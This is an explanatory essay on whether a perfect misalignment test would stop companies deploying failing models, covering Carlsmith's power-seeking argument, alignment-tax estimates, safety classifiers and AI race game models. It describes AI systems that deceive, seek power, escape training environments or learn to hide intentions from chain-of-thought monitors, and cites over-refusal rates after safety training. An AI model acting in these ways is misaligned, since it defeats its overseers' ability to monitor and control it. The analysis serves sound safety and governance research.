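# Would a perfect test for AI misalignment stop companies from deploying the models that fail it?

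## What a perfect test would settle and what it would leave open

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the objectives their designers intended. A system can disappoint its designers because it lacks skill or because it skilfully pursues something else, and it is misaligned only in the second case. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the difference with a program that trades stocks. If the program loses money because it misjudged a share price, it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. That is a failure of competence, like an employee giving a bad presentation, whereas misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company.

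Deployment means releasing a model to customers or using it inside the company that built it. Carlsmith treats it as the point when a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world, even if it acts only through people who follow its instructions. The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of an aligned model compared with an unaligned one.

A perfect alignment test would always report correctly whether a given model is misaligned. No such test exists. A 2025 post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead proposes about half a dozen imperfect safeguards that no model should be able to defeat all at once. The post accepts that this largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety, and warns that developers who reuse the same tests will end up selecting for models that slip past them. A perfect test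 would remove those worries, but it would leave open whether people and companies would keep a model out of use once they knew it had failed.

### What the verdict leaves out

What a perfect test would settle depends on which standard of alignment it applies. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to misaligned behaviour, and practically aligned if none of the inputs it will in fact receive would do so. A test of the model alone can only test for full alignment, because practical alignment depends on which inputs the model will receive. A model could therefore fail the test and then run for years without receiving an input that triggers misaligned behaviour. A developer who wants to deploy it will point this out, conceding that the model is misaligned but arguing that the company will control where and how people use it. A test of practical alignment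 could address this argument only by forecasting everything the model would ever encounter, which is a much larger assumption than a perfect test of the model alone.

A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Carlsmith's definition excludes changes to a system's internals, because a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. So a verified-aligned model, one that has passed the test, needs a new test after its developer retrains it.

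A company could also know that a model is misaligned without knowing whether it will do harm, or how much. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. That system is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it doesn't threaten anyone's long-term future. The kind of misalignment he fears is power-seeking, in which a system actively tries to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the same distinction: misaligned goals need not endanger humanity in themselves, but they could if the systems that have them systematically seek power and succeed.

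A board that knew for certain its model had failed a perfect test could still disagree in good faith about whether the model would be a nuisance or a disaster. Carlsmith's estimates give an idea of how much room there is for disagreement. Assuming that powerful planning systems are feasible, that people have strong reasons to build them, and that aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, he puts 65% on deployed systems seeking power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. If that happens, he puts 40% on the power-seeking permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put the same two steps at 50% and 30% in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire for readers of the draft. These are rough personal estimates. Carlsmith calls his own unstable, and he raised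 his overall figure for catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% in May 2022. The estimates also concern whole populations of systems, while a developer would want the figure for one model, and a perfect test would not supply either.

A failed test also doesn't give the developer an aligned model. Recognising a problem is different from solving it, as Carlsmith notes, and some apparent solutions only hide the problem. For example, a developer who penalises a model for lying may just teach it to avoid the lies that get caught. A perfect test would help, because the developer could run it again after each repair and the superficial repairs would fail. But it would not show the developer what to try next, and the repair that finally passes may be expensive. In a published exchange with Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith describes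 a world in which researchers know how to align some advanced systems, but only weaker ones, or only through costly extra training and restrictions on use. A perfect test would not remove those limits or make alignment less expensive.

Carlsmith's later essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step is) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). A perfect test would contribute a lot to risk evaluation, but somebody would still have to forecast the harm. A society could also have the test and still lack capability restraint.

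### Five links between a failed test and harm avoided

For a failed test to prevent harm, five things have to happen in turn. Each can go wrong in an ordinary way.

1. The developer runs the test. (A start-up that wants to launch before a competitor skips it.)
2. People believe the result. (A chief executive who regards AI takeover as science fiction puts the failure down to an oversensitive tool.)
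3. The result reaches someone who can stop deployment. (A safety team files it with a product manager, and the board hears of it after the launch.)
4. Those who can stop deployment prefer to stop it. (The board accepts the result and launches anyway, because it needs the revenue and expects to catch any bad behaviour early.)
5. Rivals stop too. (One company shelves its failing model, and a competitor with an equally misaligned one takes over its customers.)

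Making the test perfect would mainly strengthen belief in the result. Even that gain is partial, because a test can be infallible without everyone knowing it. Disbelieving a perfect test would always be a mistake, while it can be sensible to disbelieve a warning, meaning evidence of misalignment that a reasonable person could still explain away. But people do make such mistakes when the truth is against their interests. A perfect test improves decision-makers' tools, and the power of those tools is one of several things Carlsmith lists that shape what they believe about a system. Others include the effort they put into gathering evidence and how well they reason in general.

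The behaviour of rivals is a different problem, since no single developer controls it. Carlsmith expects the number of groups able to build advanced systems to grow over time unless someone prevents it, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one is overconfident or reckless. For example, if each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of holding back a failing model, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%.

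Holding back alone may therefore achieve little. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith writes that if a developer drops out of a race because the risks are too high, the remaining developers still pose the same risks, though the one that left can still do safety research that benefits everyone. He published the essay in March 2026 while working at Anthropic, but was speaking for himself. A developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind, but only while the lead lasts. Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint among rivals within one country, where a government can bind them all, than among rivals in different countries.

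Some harm would not depend on a decision to deploy. A capable misaligned system might break out of its training environment before anyone had decided whether to release it. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment.

### Carlsmith's deployment premise

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls Carlsmith's argument a leading formulation of the case for worry about power-seeking AI. The question of a perfect test bears on the third of the argument's six premises, that developers will find it much harder to build advanced systems that avoid misaligned power-seeking in use than to build ones that don't avoid it but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Carlsmith gives this premise a 40% probability, assuming that advanced systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them.

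Developers may want to deploy a misaligned system for either of two reasons. They may think it is safe, because it deceives them or because they overrate their ability to predict and control it. Or they may know or strongly suspect that it is dangerous and find that the incentives outweigh the danger. A perfect test removes only the mistaken belief that the system is aligned. In Carlsmith's scheme, a deployment decision depends on beliefs about alignment and on the costs and benefits of deployment if the system is aligned or if it is not. Developers who are certain that a system is misaligned still have possible benefits to weigh. The system may earn money for a good while before it misbehaves, and it may help with a disease or an energy problem in the meantime. Its developers may also expect the bad behaviour to be small, rare or easy to correct. Lawsuits, regulators, a damaged reputation,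 physical danger to the decision-makers and their families, and ordinary concern for other people all weigh against deployment.

Carlsmith does not divide his 40% between the two reasons. But most of his discussion concerns systems that behave well in testing and badly afterwards, and he does not expect even incautious developers to deliberately deploy a system that blatantly fails to do what they want. On his account, a perfect test would probably remove much of the danger. However, a misaligned model can still write excellent code and answer customers politely, so a model that fails the test may not be visibly broken.

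Carlsmith illustrates that case with a strain of chimpanzees that scientists breed to be far cleverer than humans, keep in a laboratory, and reward with food and entertainment for designing vaccines, cancer cures and military strategies. The chimpanzees do not care about being helpful and would seize power in some circumstances. Carlsmith thinks people would still find it harder and harder not to use them, particularly in a pandemic, and that those who refused would lose elections, customers and wars to those who did not. He suggests that the temptation could be too strong even for people who understood the danger. Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy, wrote that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part of Carlsmith's report. He still gave the third premise a probability of only 15%. He mainly doubted the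 claim that alignment is hard, and largely agreed with the section on deployment.

### Two expectations about a known failure

We can reasonably expect that nobody will knowingly deploy something that will ruin them. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would not fly, so there would not be a steady stream of crashes. Nobody would buy household robots that killed cats. Safety failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. When the danger is bad enough to reach the decision-makers themselves, as with an engineered virus, everyone involved has a strong incentive to keep it contained. *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI*, a short version of the argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that people who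 noticed an AI deceiving them and seeking power would try to stop it. Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing that competition already holds powerful and badly aligned agents such as Amazon and the Chinese state in check, and that a frightening enough incident could bring a moratorium while researchers worked on a solution.

Others expect competitors to deploy anyway. They compare the problem to climate change, where each emitter gets the benefit of its own emissions and the whole world shares the damage. One more deployment may add only a little to the total risk, so a developer can think its own decision harmless even when many such decisions add up to a catastrophe. If one developer cuts safety work to gain a lead, its rivals feel pressure to do the same or leave the race. People have also often risked death for power, glory or a cause, so the danger to developers' own lives may not deter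 all of them.

Much of the disagreement is about who would bear the harm. Private harm falls on the developer who deploys the failing model, and the aircraft comparison fits it well, since a manufacturer that grounds its planes avoids the harm of a crash. Shared harm falls on everyone, including developers who held back, so holding back protects a developer only if others do it too. Even then, Carlsmith argues in the 2026 essay, a developer that fears catastrophe enough may prefer to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. The answer also depends on how much better the failing model is than the best verified-aligned one, and on how likely people think the harm is. Carlsmith treats the outcome as an empirical question. He points out that pharmaceutical companies compete hard to be first without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts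 have set high enough minimum standards.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has ever had a perfect test result, so the evidence has to come from situations that resemble one in some respects. Measurements of the alignment tax can show how strong the temptation to use a failing model is, at least with present techniques, but not whether a developer would give in to it. In game models, researchers assume a temptation and work out what rational rivals would do. This can show that certainty about misalignment changes the outcome under some payoffs and makes no difference under others, but not which payoffs real companies face. Experiments and exercises come closest to a perfect test, because an experimenter can declare that the model has failed and watch what people choose, but nobody's company or life depends on the choice.

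Developers have made decisions with real stakes after bad test results, but those results were warnings rather than proof, so decisions to deploy tell us less than decisions to hold back. A company that deployed a model despite a bad result may have doubted the result. A perfect test would have removed that doubt, so the decision is weak evidence that the company would knowingly deploy a misaligned model. A company that held a model back on arguable evidence would presumably have had at least as much reason to do so on conclusive evidence. That inference is stronger, but it depends on how much the company stood to lose by delaying, since it may have had little use for the model.

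Audits of disclosure provide evidence about whether developers run tests and share the results, but outsiders can't distinguish a test that nobody ran from one that nobody published. Company policies and laws show what companies have promised or are required to do after a failed test, but only a failure that is expensive to act on would show whether they do it. Expert judgment and political reactions to past warnings are among the few sources on how belief in a result might spread beyond the company that ran the test. They are probably also the least reliable evidence about a perfect test, because experts have to guess how people would respond to certainty, and politicians reacting to past warnings could always find someone who disputed them.

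## What the aligned model costs

How tempted a developer is to deploy a model that fails the test depends on what it would give up by using a verified-aligned model instead. If the aligned model were just as good, as cheap and available as early, the developer would lose nothing by acting on a failed test. What the developer gives up is called the alignment tax, and it takes several forms that matter in different situations.

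### Three taxes and three kinds of competition

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote while at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is any ability the aligned model loses compared with the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to use.

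Leike converts a drop in a benchmark score into inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, because a company can't work out from the score alone what the drop will cost. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance on a task, the tax on that task is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and the developer keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match a single answer from the unaligned one, compute doubles and the tax is 100%.

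Leike's other example should give a tax of 30%, not 40%. He supposes that the aligned model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and multiplies 4 by 10%. But the unaligned model would also have to produce one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four answers are extra. He counts only the extra answer in his best-of-2 example. In general, if a share f of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is f × (n − 1). Converting lost performance into a tax this way works only if more attempts can recover it, so it doesn't apply to problems the aligned model cannot solve at all.

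The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier drawn a similar distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it about as early. He imagines a race in which the first system to reach some threshold improves so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses that race. If AI instead transforms the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a lasting disadvantage in cost or performance could push aligned systems out of the market.

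Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch. He expects companies to tolerate a much higher tax when they use AI for their own alignment research. If the research needed for each new model cost 1% of that model's development budget, a 1,000% tax on the AI systems doing the research would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget. Companies probably wouldn't be as tolerant for all internal uses, because a company that uses AI to build its next model faster than its rivals is again competing on performance and release date.

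### The cost of trying again

A perfect test would add its own cost, because a developer who insists on a pass may have to train several models to get one. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average. When p is 0.25, the average is four attempts, but about one developer in ten would still have no passing model after eight.

The financial cost depends on how much work each attempt repeats. If the developer starts from scratch each time, p = 0.25 quadruples the average training bill, which is a development tax of 300%. If it keeps most of the model and repeats only a final stage that makes up 10% of the cost, the three extra attempts add 30%. If each attempt takes six weeks and they run one after another, the extra attempts also add 18 weeks on average. The developer could avoid most of that delay by running attempts in parallel, but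 it would need eight at once for a 90% chance of at least one pass.

It is optimistic to assume that training attempts are independent, because models trained with the same method may all fail for the same reason. The developer would then need a better method rather than another attempt. A perfect test still makes it safe to keep trying, because a model that passes is aligned no matter how many failed before it.

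### What InstructGPT cost

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions, is an old example, but Leike describes all three of its taxes. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some benchmarks for question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would have been a smaller share of the cost of a larger model. The process took about nine months, but OpenAI could later do it in about three by reusing code and data.

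Leike does not expect that improvement to continue automatically. He thinks the same techniques will at some point stop aligning more capable models, and people will need AI to help them evaluate work that is too hard to judge on their own.

### What safety training does to reasoning

Much of the newer evidence concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They separately tested two sets of 1,000 training examples, one with a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal and the other with long reasoning. Before training, the model averaged 63.40% on three mathematics and science benchmarks and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training on the flat refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8% but also cut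 accuracy to 32.49%. Training on the longer examples reduced both by less, leaving harmful answers at 30.8% and accuracy at 56.31%.

The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built scored 40.76%, so training on flat refusals lowered the score by more than the reasoning training had raised it. The safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight GPUs, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

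These recipes were crude, and some of the damage seems to have come from them rather than from safety itself. Another model in the study, DeepSeek32B, lost only about one point on a graduate-level science benchmark after training on the longer examples, which came from a related DeepSeek model, but it also became only a little safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether unfamiliar examples cause the harm. Rewriting the flat-refusal examples to resemble the target model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the originals, and models lost more reasoning ability the further the examples were from their own output.

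*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had almost removed the average loss by November 2026. Its method trains a model on harmful requests and ordinary problems together. Safety training calls for one change to the model's parameters, s, and reasoning training calls for another, r, and the two can conflict. The method leaves s alone when s·r is zero or positive. When s·r is negative, it replaces s with s − (s·r/|r|²)r, which removes the part of s that works against r. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation holds for very small steps and real training takes larger ones.

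One safety method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 65.50 to 64.82, while five other methods left it between 59.95 and 63.49. A model twice that size improved slightly. The smaller model lost more on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where its score fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop that customers using it for programming would notice. It also wrongly refused 22.33% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.67%. That rate reached 47.67% when the researchers left out the training meant to prevent such refusals. Customers would see fewer refusals than these rates suggest, because most everyday prompts are harder to mistake for harmful ones.

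All of this training mainly teaches models to handle harmful requests from people. A model could refuse every such request and still fail the perfect test. The results show that one kind of safety training can cost a lot or almost nothing depending on how researchers do it, but we can't infer from them what it would cost to build a model that passes the test.

### Guarding a model and reading its reasoning

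Developers can also put safeguards around a model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for and block attempts to get dangerous information out of a model, such as information about chemical or biological weapons. The original version raised compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that increases of this size "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This is a fairly direct statement, from inside a developer, that the burden of a safeguard discouraged its use.

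The same researchers then cut the tax from almost a quarter of the cost of running the model to about 1% within about a year. They began by replacing the separate screens for questions and answers with one that reads the whole exchange, which caught more attacks but cost about 50% more. Next, they put a cheap screen in front, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the expensive one. Finally, they built a screen that reuses the model's own internal calculations, which costs almost nothing extra. The final system was more than 40 times cheaper than the single whole-exchange screen and refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

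False alarms affect some customers far more than the average. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general-knowledge benchmark but 26.05% of those in a graduate-level one. At that rate, a chemistry company might well switch to another provider. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so this drawback may also shrink.

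But putting a classifier around a failing model does not change the model. It could even make the model more tempting to deploy, since the developer could tell itself that it had gotten most of the safety for 1% of the compute. These classifiers screen for dangerous information and might not detect a model pursuing its own ends.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent, but this works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training can improve behaviour at first, but too much of it teaches the model to hide its intentions. To keep the reasoning revealing, a developer may have to forgo some of the improvement, a loss researchers call a monitorability tax.

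There is no settled figure yet for how much ability a model loses when it is aligned. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between ability and monitorability. In one small model, the more monitorable versions tended to be worse at mathematics but better at programming. Training another model on instructions made its reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes extra training intended to make reasoning more monitorable without substantially reducing ability. It also notes that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to produce reassuring reasoning and conceal the rest.

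A perfect test would save some of the money spent on monitoring models. A developer that knows its model is aligned has less reason to watch it for bad intentions, though the developer would still want to stop people from misusing it.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems may also reduce the development tax by doing some of the alignment work themselves. In an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods against ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user and power-seeking. The agents worked on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. The best methods reduced all ten faults and kept working on models up to 4.7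 times larger.

To protect capability, the researchers checked every trained model on benchmarks for general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's. Some methods failed this check. It limits the loss of capability but doesn't measure it precisely, since a loss too small to separate the intervals would pass. So the study shows that agents can find repairs that cause no clear loss on three benchmarks, but not that a typical repair causes no loss.

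Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour to propose competing ideas. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computing power for training. Chen and colleagues also had agents running on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's alignment scores on the ten faults. Published recipes for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use hundreds or thousands of times as much data for alignment, but they are designed to address much more than ten faults.

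### From delay to lag

The commercial cost of a delay depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its September 2026 estimate was similar, at 14. At 15 points a year, the best score would rise by about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52) in six weeks, the length of a delay that Anthropic accepted in training, and by about 5.2 points over the 18 weeks of repeated attempts in the earlier example.

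GPT-5 scored 150 on this index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra*. Six weeks of progress is worth about 1.7 points, a tenth of the gap between those two OpenAI models. Gaps between rivals can be much smaller. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra level at 53 points (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). By the end of that month it had scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That index uses a different scale, so we can't subtract Epoch's 1.7 points from its scores. But when the leaders are level, a six-week delay can easily decide who is ahead, though a developer that waits would probably still be ahead of the best open-weight models.

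The yearly rate also averages out sudden changes. A six-week delay may do a company little harm if no rival releases a model during it, but the company may lose its lead if one does. If every developer waits six weeks, none falls behind the others. The effect also depends on what the company delays. If it holds back a finished model while training the next one, it can catch up at the next release, but if it stops training, its later models may be late too.

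### Whether the market rewards alignment

The alignment tax is arguably small or even negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. Human raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Alignment training made the product worth buying because, as Leike explains, pretrained models aren't trained to help and are therefore hard to use.

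Leike also gives a possible counterexample. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, and its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions, became more widely used. He notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not have been the reason.

Aschenbrenner argues that even a developer who cares only about winning should invest heavily in alignment. He doubts that any board would release, or any government allow, a system that people widely believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. On this view, a developer with a convincing solution can deploy while its rivals are still arguing about theirs. A perfect test would help that developer a great deal by removing the ambiguity he expects to delay companies. But his argument depends on a forecast of how society will react,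 and his main precedent for it is the sudden and clumsy response to covid.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has already improved alignment. His evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in long scenarios designed to bring out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. By its scores, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially better aligned during 2025 while also becoming more capable. Rinehart treats xAI as an exception, but it faced the same competition, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Developers also use such scores as targets, which is useful but makes the scores less reliable as independent evidence. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue after the next large increase in capability.

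These arguments are strongest for faults that customers can see. People will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't lie, so companies have good reason to supply one. But a model that fails the test may be just as polite and useful as one that passes, and customers who can't see the difference have no reason to pay more for the aligned model. A perfect test could change this if the developer published the result, because buyers could then ask for a model that passed. They would still have to care enough about the result to accept a higher price or a weaker product.

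The measurements have a similar gap. They mostly concern refusals, usefulness and mild faults in today's models, while the systems that worry Carlsmith are far more capable and may hide what they are trying to do. The power-seeking that Chen and colleagues studied comes closer, but it appeared in a model with 3 billion parameters, and a benchmark could score it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a new model is aligned, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A perfect test would expose the mistake, but the developer might have no method that produces a passing model. Estimates of alignment's overhead, whether 1% or 300%, would then no longer apply, because there would be no aligned model of the same ability.

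## Game models of a race in which failure is known

A developer with a failing model has to consider its rivals as well as the alignment tax, because their choices affect what it earns and how safe it is. Game theorists study such situations by listing each player's payoff for every combination of choices, then looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Published models of AI races differ on whether a large enough danger would stop the race, and a small example with invented numbers shows most of the reasons.

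### A worked example

Suppose developers A and B each have a failing model and must decide whether to deploy it or hold it back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one deploys, it earns 10, and the other loses 2 because some of its customers leave. If both deploy, they split the market and earn 4 each. Whether one or both deploy, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and costs each developer L, even if it held back. The table shows A's payoff after subtracting the expected loss, p × L.

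| Choices | No catastrophe | p = 0.2, L = 40 | p = 1, L = 40 | p = 1, L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A deploys, B holds back | 10 | 2 | −30 | 4 |
| A holds back, B deploys | −2 | −10 | −42 | −8 |
| Both deploy | 4 | −4 | −36 | −2 |

When p is 0.2 and L is 40, the expected loss is 8. If B holds back, A gets 2 by deploying and 0 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets −4 by deploying and −10 by holding back. A therefore does better by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both deploy and get −4 each, although they would each get 0 if both held back.

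Now suppose the developers learn that catastrophe is certain. A would lose 30 by deploying alone, so it should hold back if B does. But if B deploys, A gets −36 by also deploying and −42 by holding back. This is a trust dilemma, in which each developer does best by matching its rival's choice.

Certainty doesn't have this effect if the harm is small. With p still at 1 but L at only 6, deploying is again better whatever B does. An example might be a model that is sure to cause a scandal and bring stricter regulation for the whole industry. Both developers would regret the scandal, but each would still prefer the revenue.

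A failed test may also leave a developer's expected loss unchanged. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which the developer would lose 40. A developer that was already sure its model was misaligned expects to lose 8 both before and after the test. A developer that had put the chance of misalignment at 50% would see its expected loss double from 4 to 8, but it could still earn 10 by deploying alone.

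In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the expected loss exceeds 10, the amount a developer can earn by deploying alone. When the expected loss is below 4, there is no dilemma, because both developers do better if both deploy than if both hold back. The race that people played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar threshold, where players do better under mutual caution only if the private risk exceeds about 13%.

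### How much trust is enough

In a trust dilemma, A has to guess what B will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A should hold back too when q is greater than 6/(pL − 4). If L is 40, A would have to be more than 75% confident that B will hold back when p is 0.3, more than 37.5% when p is 0.5, and more than about 17% when p is 1. So evidence that makes catastrophe more certain can help in two ways, by giving A a reason to hold back if B does and by reducing how much A has to trust B.

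*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, face a trust dilemma. The paper accepts two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. It argues that, on those assumptions, a race could provoke a rival to attack, leave the winner unable to control its system, or give the few people in charge of the system power over their own country. Both states would therefore prefer that nobody raced.

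In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other is more than one-ninth likely to do so. This is why they say that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

But a state can prefer mutual restraint and still race out of fear. In another of their examples, the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds one, accepting a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% risk. A perfect test could reverse this decision if it proved that the American system would escape control, because the United States would then be choosing between certain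 disaster and a 20% chance of it.

The argument applies less well to companies. The states in this model want superintelligence only for security, so a state has no reason to take even a small risk if it knows its rival will hold back. A company could still make money by deploying, even if it knew its rival would hold back. This is why restraint is possible in the worked example only if the expected loss exceeds 10.

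Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. They say that people who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that view. They argue that these people underestimate the dangers of a race and overestimate the winner's chance of dominating everyone else. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a state can influence what its opponent does.

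The payoffs determine how sure a company must be that its opponent will race before it should race too. In the worked example, even when catastrophe is certain, A should deploy if it thinks B is more than 83% likely to. Raising L from 40 to about 600 would raise that threshold to 99%. So the conclusion that racing serves nobody is most convincing when the disaster is enormous compared with the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs in their table matters, so the table can't show whether the disaster is large enough to support that conclusion.

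Beliefs about the rival can also be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many American politicians and executives talk as if a race were under way. If they are right, American preparations to win a race could start one. An alignment test would not correct that mistake, because it does not reveal another country's plans.

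### Who bears the harm

Race models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about who suffers from a disaster, whether rivals can see each other hold back, and how far apart the rivals are. A perfect test changes developers' estimates of the risk. It doesn't directly change any of these three conditions, but governments and companies could use its results to change them.

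The worked example assumes shared harm. Suppose instead that the harm falls only on the company that deploys. If catastrophe is certain and lowers that company's payoff by 40, A loses 30 by deploying alone, 36 by deploying alongside B, and at most 2 by holding back. Like the aircraft maker with a faulty plane, A should hold back whatever B does, so it doesn't need to trust B.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result for shared harm. Two rivals are close to building AGI. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and becomes the leader. With probability π the system is aligned and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both rivals lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

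- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of the disaster. For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 20. Each rival wants to deploy first once V exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V exceeds 22. If D rises to 200, the second figure rises to 202 but the first stays at 2. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region" because rivals in it rush to deploy something they expect to lose from.

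The size of the catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one rival waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. It also cancels out in the worked example whenever B deploys. A is then 6 better off deploying than holding back, whether the loss L is 6 or 40. But if B holds back, A can prevent the catastrophe by holding back too, so the size of L matters a great deal to A's choice.

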